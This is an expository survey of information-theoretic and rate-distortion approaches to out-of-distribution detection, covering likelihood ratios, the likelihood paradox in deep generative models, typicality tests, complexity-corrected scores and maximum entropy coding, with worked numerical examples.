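# Information-theoretic and rate-distortion approaches to out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

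## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and the measures used to score it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Suppose a neural network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and someone gives it a photograph of an airplane. The network will still answer "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that an airplane can have the features that separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

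High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is dangerous because people often rely on a model's confidence to decide whether to take a second look. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. They were concerned that medical models would diagnose with high confidence in cases where a doctor should step in. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* describes the same pattern in models that process scans, which are highly certain even on the abnormal images where they fail. The standard example in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), is a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control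 when it meets an object absent from its training data.

An OOD detector scores each input separately and compares the score with a threshold. Information-theoretic detectors base this score on data compression. A code designed for the training data can represent familiar inputs in few bits, but it needs more bits for unfamiliar ones or reproduces them with larger errors.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

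An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs can depart from that distribution in two ways. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, and covariate shift changes the appearance of known classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes and gives examples from driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that was not trained on bicycles. Night-time is a covariate shift because the objects are familiar but look different, and the system will probably perform worse.

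Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Most people want the classifier to label the sketch correctly, so most OOD research looks only for new classes. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps reject any input that differs from its training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, instead counts a blurry image of a dog as ID. It will be hard to make a compression-based score follow that rule, because blur changes how many bits an image needs, regardless of what the image shows.

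Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs hardly resemble it, but the dividing line has changed between versions of one benchmark. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), called a test set near if it had only semantic shift and far if it also had an obvious covariate shift. The later version groups test sets by content where possible. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects are near, and digits or textures are far. Content was too ambiguous a criterion with a thousand training classes, so the later version groups those test sets by how hard existing detectors found them, which makes far OOD inputs easier to detect by construction.

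Anomaly detection overlaps with OOD detection, and surveys distinguish the two differently. For Yang and colleagues, an anomaly detector treats all normal data as one group, while an OOD detector usually sits beside a classifier that must still sort familiar inputs into classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, emphasize that the training set in anomaly detection may already contain some anomalies. For the design of scores, it matters more that a rare input can be a genuine sample of the training distribution. For example, a hairless cat is an outlier among cat photographs, but there is no distribution shift if the training data contain hairless cats at their natural rate.

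Predicting misclassifications is a separate problem from detecting OOD inputs. A dim photograph that could show a cat or a small dog is in-distribution, but the classifier will probably misclassify it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best score for deciding when a classifier should abstain is the expected loss of its prediction on the input. For OOD detection, the best score depends only on how often the in-distribution and OOD distributions each produce the input, and the classifier's prediction does not affect it.

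### The best test, and the assumption inside every other one

Suppose, unrealistically, that both distributions are available. Take inputs of three kinds, with these probabilities:

| Kind of input | Probability if ID | Probability if OOD | Ratio, OOD to ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.80 | 13.3 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

If a detector may raise false alarms on at most 6% of ID inputs, it should flag B, which catches 80% of the OOD inputs. A detector that uses only rarity flags C first, which catches 10% of the OOD inputs. It can't also flag B, because that would raise the false alarm rate to 10%.

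The last column is the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, thresholding this ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) also gives the probability that a given input is OOD when a share α of all inputs is: 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α × ratio)). For any fixed α, this probability rises with the ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order, but its value also depends on α. For kind B, it is 93% when half of all inputs are OOD, but only 12% when one in a hundred is.

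The OOD distribution is unknown in practice, so every usable score substitutes something for it, and Zhang and Wischik show how to work out what a given score substitutes. Flagging inputs of low probability density amounts to dividing that density by a constant, which assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. In the table, an OOD distribution with one third on each kind would rank C first, then B, then A, so rarity would be the right guide. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves the general statement, and *FLatS* (2023) finds the same uniform assumption in most detectors that measure distance from the training data. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. A distribution that is uniform over pixel values is generally not uniform over a network's internal features, so the same rule makes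 a different assumption in each space. The 2025 proof shows that density works in a space where OOD data are uniform, but it leaves open how to find such a space.

Other scores rest on stranger implicit assumptions. One popular correction adds an image's compressed file size, in bits, to its log density, also in bits. This is a likelihood ratio in which OOD images become half as likely with every extra bit of file size. Another detector flags inputs when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. This implicitly treats the OOD distribution as the ID distribution reweighted toward ambiguous inputs, an assumption violated by the airplane that the classifier confidently misread. Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what such a reweighted distribution would look like.

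One can also collect outliers and train a classifier to separate them from the training data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the optimal such classifier ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Choosing the outliers then means assuming what unfamiliar inputs look like.

Every score depends on some assumption about the OOD distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for any test built on the ID density, there are OOD distributions against which it does no better than chance. To illustrate the proof, suppose two kinds of input each have ID probability 0.05, and the OOD source produces the first with probability 0.10 and never produces the second, with everything else unchanged. A detector that uses only ID probabilities gets the same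 values with the same frequencies from both sources, so it cannot distinguish them. Scoring the two kinds differently would fix this case but leave others undetected, because one number per input cannot capture every difference between two distributions.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never coincide, because any finite training sample fits infinitely many ID distributions and no single rule works for all of them. Detection becomes learnable once a fixed minimum distance separates ID from OOD inputs. These results describe the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that real data and benchmarks are easier, which would explain why detectors often work.

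### Code length, divergence and information

Compression scores start with the code length of an input x under a model p, which is −log₂ p(x) bits. This is the length x would have in an ideal lossless code, which gives probable inputs shorter descriptions than improbable ones. For example, if a stream of pictures is three quarters cats and one quarter dogs, and only the animal is recorded, "cat" has a code length of 0.415 bits and "dog" has 2 bits. Code lengths can be fractional because a code for long sequences can approach them on average. If the model also gave "airplane" a probability of one in a thousand, its code length would be about 10 bits.

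Entropy is the expected code length when the model is correct. For the animals it is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits per picture, compared with 1 bit for an even mix. A long sequence of pictures nearly always has a code length per picture close to the entropy, and the sequences with this property form the typical set.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the expected extra code length from coding samples of P with a code made for Q. It equals the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples from P. Suppose the stream changes to half cats and half dogs while the code stays the same. The average picture now takes 0.5 × 0.415 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.208 bits, while a code made for the new mix would need 1, so the divergence is 0.208 bits. In the other direction, coding the old stream with a code for an even mix takes 0.189 extra bits per picture. Because the two values differ, the definition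 of a score based on KL divergence must specify the direction.

Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a clerk writes down the animal in each picture from the original stream and is wrong one time in ten, the clerk writes "cat" 70% of the time, and the notes have an entropy of 0.881 bits. Someone who can see the picture still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the note because of the clerk's errors. The difference, 0.412 bits, is the mutual information between picture and note.

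The same quantity is an average of KL divergences, and this form matters more for scoring single inputs. For each picture, compare the notes it would produce with the overall 70/30 mix of notes:

- a cat gives "cat" 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.168 bits from the mix;
- a dog gives "dog" 90% of the time, a divergence of 1.146 bits.

Their average, weighted by three quarters and one quarter, is 0.412. The divergence for the rarer animal is almost seven times as large as for the common one. In a neural network, the clerk corresponds to the encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and the mix corresponds to the marginal, the distribution of representations over all training inputs. The divergence for one input is its rate.

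### Compression with errors allowed

Lossless coding keeps everything. Lossy coding replaces each input x by a stand-in x̂ and accepts a cost d(x, x̂), the distortion. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, describes the exchange between the two. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂) over all encodings p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

Mutual information is used here because it is the lower limit on the average number of bits needed to specify the compressed representation of an input (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999, *The information bottleneck method*).

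For a Gaussian source with variance σ² and squared error as distortion, the rate is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) when D is below σ². With σ² = 1 and D = 0.25, the rate is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Each additional bit divides the error by four, so a second bit reduces it to 0.0625. At D = 1 the rate is zero, because always guessing the mean requires no stored information and gives a mean squared error equal to the variance.

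Few sources have a formula for the rate-distortion curve. For the rest, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the minimum rate numerically by alternating two steps. It starts from a guess about how often the code will use each stand-in. The first step divides each input among the stand-ins, giving a stand-in more weight the more often it is used and exponentially less weight the higher its distortion for that input. The second step recalculates how often each stand-in is used. A parameter β sets how heavily distortion is penalized, so running the algorithm at many values of β traces out the whole curve. Tishby and colleagues note that for a fixed set of stand-ins the iterations converge to a unique minimum.

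The clerk's labeling is the first step of this computation. If a wrong label counts as a distortion of 1, β is chosen so that an error divides the weight by nine, and "cat" and "dog" start equally popular, then the first assignment labels both animals correctly 90% of the time. "Cat" is now the more popular label, at 70%, so the next round labels 95% of cats correctly but only 79% of dogs. The process settles at 97.5% of cats and 67.5% of dogs. The overall error rate is again one in ten, but the rate has fallen from the clerk's 0.412 bits to 0.342, the minimum for that error level. The optimal code saves bits by labeling the rare animal less accurately. This is the basic reason to expect large distortions on unfamiliar inputs, although the rare animal here was in the training stream, unlike an airplane.

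Rate-distortion theory leaves the user to choose the codebook, which is the set of stand-ins, and the distortion measure. Blahut–Arimoto takes the codebook as given, and choosing good stand-ins at the same time generally has no unique solution. Tishby and colleagues objected that an arbitrary distortion function amounts to an arbitrary selection of features, so they proposed the information bottleneck, where a label determines what is worth keeping. Their objection is stronger for OOD detection, because the distortion measure also determines which departures from the training data can be detected.

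### Grading a detector

Suppose a higher score means a more unfamiliar input. Nineteen of twenty ID inputs score 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, and the other scores 60. Five OOD inputs score 25, 44, 50, 56 and 70.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. There are 100 such pairs in this example. The OOD input at 25 scores higher than 12 ID inputs, the next three score higher than 19 each, and the last scores higher than all 20. That makes 89 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier assigned high confidence to noise, but using its confidence as the score still gave an AUROC of 0.90 on that noise, because it usually assigned even higher confidence to real digits.

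FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, a threshold of 40 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs. It also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, which scores 25, so FPR95 is 20%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this convention, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. OpenOOD v1.5 instead treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, the threshold must be lowered until it catches all five OOD inputs, which also flags eight of the twenty ID inputs and gives an FPR95 of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 values from different papers can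 be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues tested a network on small cropped photographs from outside its training classes. The baseline score had an AUROC of 0.953 but accepted 34.7% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold. Their own method, ODIN, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly perturbs the image, raised AUROC only to 0.991 but reduced the share of OOD images accepted to 4.3%. Neither AUROC nor this error rate accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use.

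Most experiments on these scores use a few image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all tiny color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in a hundred other classes, and serves as near OOD for CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and is the usual far OOD set for both. FashionMNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. The common version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. ImageNet-O contains photographs from outside those classes that a standard classifier had confidently mistaken for members of them, which makes it a hard test. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tested ODIN on a range of networks, and the lowest false positive rate at the 95% setting was 77%.

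## Probability density, code length and typicality

The simplest compression score is the code length itself. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a probability density to the training data and flagging any input with a low density, which means a long code. Unlike a classifier, a density model has to model the whole input, so one trained on cats and dogs should assign a low density to an airplane. For a long time, no density model fit photographs well enough to test the method on them, and when suitable models arrived, it failed on some of the easiest cases.

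### The likelihood paradox

The models in question are deep generative models, neural networks that learn a distribution from examples and can produce new samples from it. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image x reversibly into a latent vector z of the same size. Training makes the latent vectors of training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

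log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|,

where the second term, the volume term, corrects for how much the transformation stretches space around x. A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives only a bound on the density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on several image collections and measured code length in bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has three color values. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.

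| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave SVHN's house-number images codes about 3,300 bits shorter per image than those for CIFAR-10 test images. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way. The gap was there throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not remove it. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images longer codes than SVHN images. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result.

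Code length is then a much worse detector than guessing. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 for SVHN with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Flipping the sign of the score would raise this to 0.917, but it would also lower the AUROC for random noise from 1 to 0.

### Why simple images get short codes

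The average code length of inputs from any source q, under a model p, splits into two parts:

average code length = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

Here H(q) is the entropy of the source, which measures how varied the source is and can easily be larger than the divergence. Only the divergence measures unfamiliarity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, credit this account of the paradox to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

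The stream of pictures from the previous section, three quarters cats and one quarter dogs, shows how this happens. Its average code length is 0.811 bits. If the stream changes to cats only, the new source has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.415 bits from the old one, so the average code length falls to 0.415 bits even though the distribution has changed.

The Glow figures allow a similar estimate for real images. A Glow trained on SVHN codes SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension, so the entropy of SVHN can't be much higher than that. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 codes the same images at 2.389. The difference of 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image, is a lower bound on the divergence between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 model. This is plenty of evidence that SVHN images are unfamiliar to the model, but SVHN's lower entropy shortens their code by more than the divergence lengthens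 it.

Nalisnick and colleagues gave a more specific explanation in terms of pixel variance. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around the mean image, which is roughly the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also restricted Glow so that its volume term was the same for every image. The predicted advantage of SVHN in average log density is then

(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

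where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and the α's depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each color channel, summed over pixel positions. Squares can't be negative, so the prediction favors SVHN whatever the weights are. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. Moving pixel values toward middle gray shortened the codes of both collections, as the formula predicts. The derivation doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, where the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, and the volume term outweighed it.

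Variance is a crude measure of complexity, and Serrà and colleagues tested complexity more directly. When they averaged images of random noise over blocks, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the images steadily shorter codes as the blocks grew. They also compressed images from a dozen collections with ordinary lossless formats. The correlation between compressed size and log likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. File size alone detected SVHN about as badly as the neural network did, with an AUROC of 0.077. In these tests, the model's code length mostly measured how hard an image is to compress.

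### High density with little probability

The remaining part of the paradox is that samples from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 contain no house numbers, even though the model assigns higher density to SVHN's house-number images than to CIFAR-10 images. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density can still have hardly any probability if its volume is small enough.

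A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but its samples almost never land near there. Its log density, in nats (units of 1.44 bits), is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. The log density at the origin is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at the typical distance, so the density is about 2²²¹⁶ times as high. But a ball around the origin with half the typical radius has only 2⁻³⁰⁷² times the volume of a ball with the full typical radius. Even if the density were at its peak throughout the smaller ball, a sample would land there with probability below 2⁻⁸⁵⁶.

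If the Gaussian is a distribution over images centered on uniform gray, the gray image has the highest density, but sampling will practically never produce it. Similarly, among the inputs that Nalisnick and colleagues tried on the trained CIFAR-10 model, images of a single color had the shortest codes, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the small volume by local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its density. For example, a point on a circle has a local intrinsic dimension of 1. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they lie on lower-dimensional sets.

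Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, one shaped like a sheet and the other like a thread. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.00001 in the narrow ones, and only one sample in ten thousand comes from the thread, the density at the center of the thread is still ten times that at the center of the sheet. Training does little to prevent this, because giving the thread that much probability when no training data lie there lengthens the codes of the training data by only 0.00014 bits per input.

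This account also explains the direction of the paradox. If the OOD images were more complex than the training images, a high density over them would cover a large volume, and the model would have to generate such images. The account doesn't explain why the density peaks at house numbers in particular. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, which found that the convolutional architecture responds mainly to local pixel correlations, many of which are shared by unrelated photographs.

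Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attributed the paradox to errors in the estimated density. Kamkari and colleagues reply that flows also assigned higher densities to OOD images than to images they had generated themselves, so a mismatch between model and training data can't fully explain the paradox. The two positions partly agree, because Kamkari and colleagues also hold that the fitted density is wrong on a set of tiny volume.

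Their detector accepts an input as ID only if its density and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the latent vector appreciably changes the image. They set the threshold for an appreciable change using only the training data. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.063 with density alone to 0.936 for SVHN, and from 0.391 to 0.655 for celebrity faces.

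These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. A detector with two thresholds has many settings at each false alarm rate, and the reported AUROC uses the best of them, which one can identify only with OOD examples. One of the settings ignores dimension, so by this measure the method can never do worse than density alone. The improvement on SVHN is too large for this to explain, but the tie with density on the reverse test, 0.987 for a flow trained on SVHN and given CIFAR-10, is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

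### Testing for typicality

The Gaussian example suggests a different remedy, which is to flag codes that are too short as well as codes that are too long. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the definition of the typical set into a test. A batch of M inputs passes if

| average code length of the batch − H | ≤ ε,

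where H is the entropy of the model. They estimate H by the average code length of the training images, which worked better than using samples from the model. To set ε, they draw many batches of size M from held-out training data, compute the left-hand side for each, and take the value that 99% of the batches stay under.

For a single input to the standard Gaussian, the left-hand side is ½ |3072 − ‖x‖²| nats. This is 1,536 at the origin, while samples have a spread of about 39 nats. The test therefore rejects the gray image with ease. For real models, the share of batches that it rejected was as follows, with false alarms on at most 2% of ID batches:

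| Glow trained on | Batches of | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test needs batches because the code lengths of individual images vary a lot, and the ranges for ID and OOD images overlap. Averaging over M images divides the spread by √M and leaves the difference between the means unchanged. This works when the whole batch comes from one unfamiliar source, such as a faulty camera, but a single OOD image among 24 ID images has little effect on the average.

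Batches don't help either when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data have the same average code length. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it rejected 1% of 25-image batches of letters. With a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average code length of CIFAR images was closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces, so no choice of ε could have separated them.

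Serrà and colleagues tried the single-image version, which scores an image by how far its log likelihood is from the average. With Glow and CIFAR-10, AUROC for SVHN was 0.845, a great improvement on 0.083. For celebrity faces, though, it was 0.458, and plain code length had managed 0.621. The faces had slightly longer codes than the training images, and a two-sided score throws that information away. (Their comparison with earlier methods also lists 0.420 for the typicality test on SVHN. That number is the share of two-image batches rejected and not an AUROC, so it makes the test look worse than guessing when it isn't.)

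A flow offers another way to test typicality, since its latent vectors should lie at a distance of about 55.4 from the origin. Choi and colleagues found that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces to average distances between 42 and 54, so even the training distribution's average was below the expected distance. When Nalisnick and colleagues scored inputs by their deviation from the expected distance, they detected only 35% of SVHN batches of 25, possibly because this score leaves out the volume term.

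Choi and colleagues had more success with a score that, by their own reasoning, shouldn't have worked. They trained five models and subtracted the variance of the five log likelihoods from their mean. On a toy Gaussian, this score is highest at the origin, as density is, so it can't identify atypical points. It detects disagreement between models instead. It still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce that performance, but Li and colleagues later reran the method with five VAEs in *Resultant* and got 0.943.

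Another problem with typicality is that it depends on the statistic used to measure it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues ask why a Gaussian sample should be judged by its distance from the origin rather than by, say, the average of its coordinates. Judged by the average, the origin is perfectly typical. Conversely, a point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is exactly √3072 from the origin, so it gets a perfect score on the typicality test. But the average coordinate of a real sample is within a few hundredths of zero, and this point's average is 1, which is 55 standard deviations away.

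Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a partial answer. It computes several summary statistics for each training input, fits a second, much simpler density to those statistics, and flags inputs whose combination of values is rare. If the statistics included distance from the origin and average coordinate, it would catch both the origin and the point of all ones. Someone still has to choose the statistics, and the method will miss inputs that are unusual only in other respects.

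### Subtracting a second code length

If code length is unfamiliarity plus complexity, one can try to measure the complexity separately and subtract it. The score then has the form

S(x) = code length under the trained model − code length under a reference model.

This is a log-likelihood ratio in which the reference model replaces the unknown OOD distribution, so it is the best possible test if OOD inputs follow the reference model.

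Ren and colleagues proposed such a ratio in 2019. They suspected that background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit, cause the paradox. Their reference is a second generative model, trained on copies of the training images with randomly altered pixels. The alterations should destroy the content of an image but preserve its background statistics. If both models code the background equally well, that part cancels in the subtraction and only the content remains. Using this reference amounts to assuming that OOD inputs look like altered training images. The user must also choose how much to alter the images and how strongly to penalize the second model's weights.

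Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor as the reference, so they don't need to train a second model. Suppose the compressor needs 5.0 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.5 for a house number. Subtracting these from Glow's averages of 3.46 and 2.39 gives scores of −1.54 and −1.11. Glow saves fewer bits over the compressor on the house number, so the house number counts as more unfamiliar. The compressor implies an OOD distribution that assigns higher probability to images that compress well, whatever they show.

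With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and FLIF as the compressor, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.950, compared with 0.083 for code length alone. The AUROC also rose from 0.621 to 0.863 for celebrity faces and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100. However, Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the training images rather than with new CIFAR-10 images. In the same comparison, new CIFAR-10 images got an AUROC of 0.618, when it should be near 0.5 because they are not OOD. Some of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably due to the score separating training images from any new images. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUROC was 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 images and 0.535 for CIFAR-100, so both this effect and the detection of CIFAR-100 mostly disappeared.

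Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free, but a user must still choose a compressor. For the same Glow and SVHN, AUROC was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the order reversed, with 0.841 for PNG and 0.493 for JPEG2000. FLIF did well on both pairs. It's hard to see how a user could choose a compressor without OOD examples, although Serrà and colleagues suggest that better compressors tend to give better scores.

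Kamkari and colleagues have since rerun both ratios on their own flow models, and Li and colleagues did the same on their own VAEs in *Resultant*. The table gives their AUROC results, with the training set first in each pair.

| Score | Model | CIFAR-10, SVHN | FashionMNIST, MNIST | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | Flow | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| Code length | VAE | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.999 |
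| Minus background model | Flow | 0.299 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Minus background model | VAE | 0.298 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Minus compressed size | Flow | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.771 |
| Minus compressed size | VAE | 0.757 | 0.990 | 0.993 |

Ren and colleagues reported 0.912 for SVHN with their background model, but both reruns scored far below that. The compressor did better. Earlier comparisons often left out the test in the last column because plain code length already solves it. Subtracting a reference made the flow considerably worse on this test, which is expected if the reference describes the wrong OOD data. A compressor gives simpler images shorter codes, and CIFAR-10 images are more complex than house numbers, so the correction removes a difference that correctly separated the two datasets.

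*Resultant* argues that a new score should at least match plain code length on every pair. Its own score includes a complexity term that penalizes images that are simpler or more complex than the average training image. With this term and a correction to the VAE's latent distribution, the score reached 0.945, 0.992 and 0.999 on the three pairs in the table. The guarantee behind it assumes that OOD and training images differ in average complexity, and the term contributes nothing when they don't.

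### Letting the data choose the alternative

Maximum entropy coding builds its reference model from the test data, whereas the reference models discussed so far are fixed before any test input arrives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2024) motivates this approach with a case where code length under the training distribution is useless. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, every sequence of numbers in that range has the same density, even one whose numbers are all below one half. A detector can flag that sequence only by finding another distribution that describes it better.

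Their method measures a statistic of a batch of M test inputs, such as the mean or a histogram. Among all distributions with that value of the statistic, it picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the statistic. It then computes how many bits the batch would take under a code designed for this distribution. If this code length is shorter than the batch's code length under the training distribution by more than a set margin, the method flags the batch as OOD.

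The total code length has to include the bits for describing the statistic. This follows Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which judges an explanation by its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using it. If those bits were left out, a detector could always find a distribution tailored to the batch, and every batch would look OOD.

Take 20 numbers that should be uniform between 0 and 1, and a histogram with two bins. Relative to the uniform code, the histogram code costs

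20 × H(bin shares) − 20 + ½ log₂ 20 bits,

where the last term, 2.2 bits, pays for the bin counts. There is also a small fixed cost for announcing the number of bins, which can be ignored here. If all 20 numbers fall in the lower half, the entropy of the bin shares is zero and the histogram saves 17.8 bits, which is strong evidence against uniformity. With a split of 14 to 6 it saves 0.2 bits, and with an even split it loses 2.2.

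Using more bins can reveal finer irregularities but makes small deviations harder to detect. Abolfazli and colleagues prove that, for large batches, the smallest detectable KL divergence from the training distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/M and grows nearly linearly with the number of quantities in the statistic. They therefore combine simple and complex statistics, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its description length. This implicitly assumes that OOD data departs from the training distribution in one of the listed statistics, more probably in a simple one.

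The training distribution of photographs is unknown, so the method first uses a generative network to map them to latent vectors that should be Gaussian. It then looks for unexpected correlations between latent coordinates and unexpected distances from the origin. On synthetic data, it beat a multidimensional version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples share a distribution, in all six scenarios. On real data, Abolfazli and colleagues report better results than other generative detectors in most of their comparisons. Errors in the mapping can make the test less reliable, and Choi and colleagues found that Glow's latent vectors for ordinary training images can be some way from Gaussian. Like the typicality test, the method also needs more than one input at a time, because a single input gives little basis for estimating an alternative.

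### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raised a more basic objection to density scores in 2021. An input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it, and an invertible change of coordinates can switch which of two inputs has the higher density.

If the training data follow a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the density is 0.352 at x = 0.5 and 0.054 at x = 2, so a density detector scores x = 2 as more unfamiliar. Recording each value as y = tanh(x) squeezes the line into the interval from −1 to 1 without losing information, since x can be recovered from y. The new density is the old one divided by the slope of tanh, which is 0.786 at x = 0.5 and 0.071 at x = 2. The densities become 0.448 and 0.764, so the detector now scores x = 0.5 as more unfamiliar. One can also choose coordinates in which the training data are exactly uniform. Every possible input then has the same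 density and is perfectly typical, so neither the density score nor the typicality test can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

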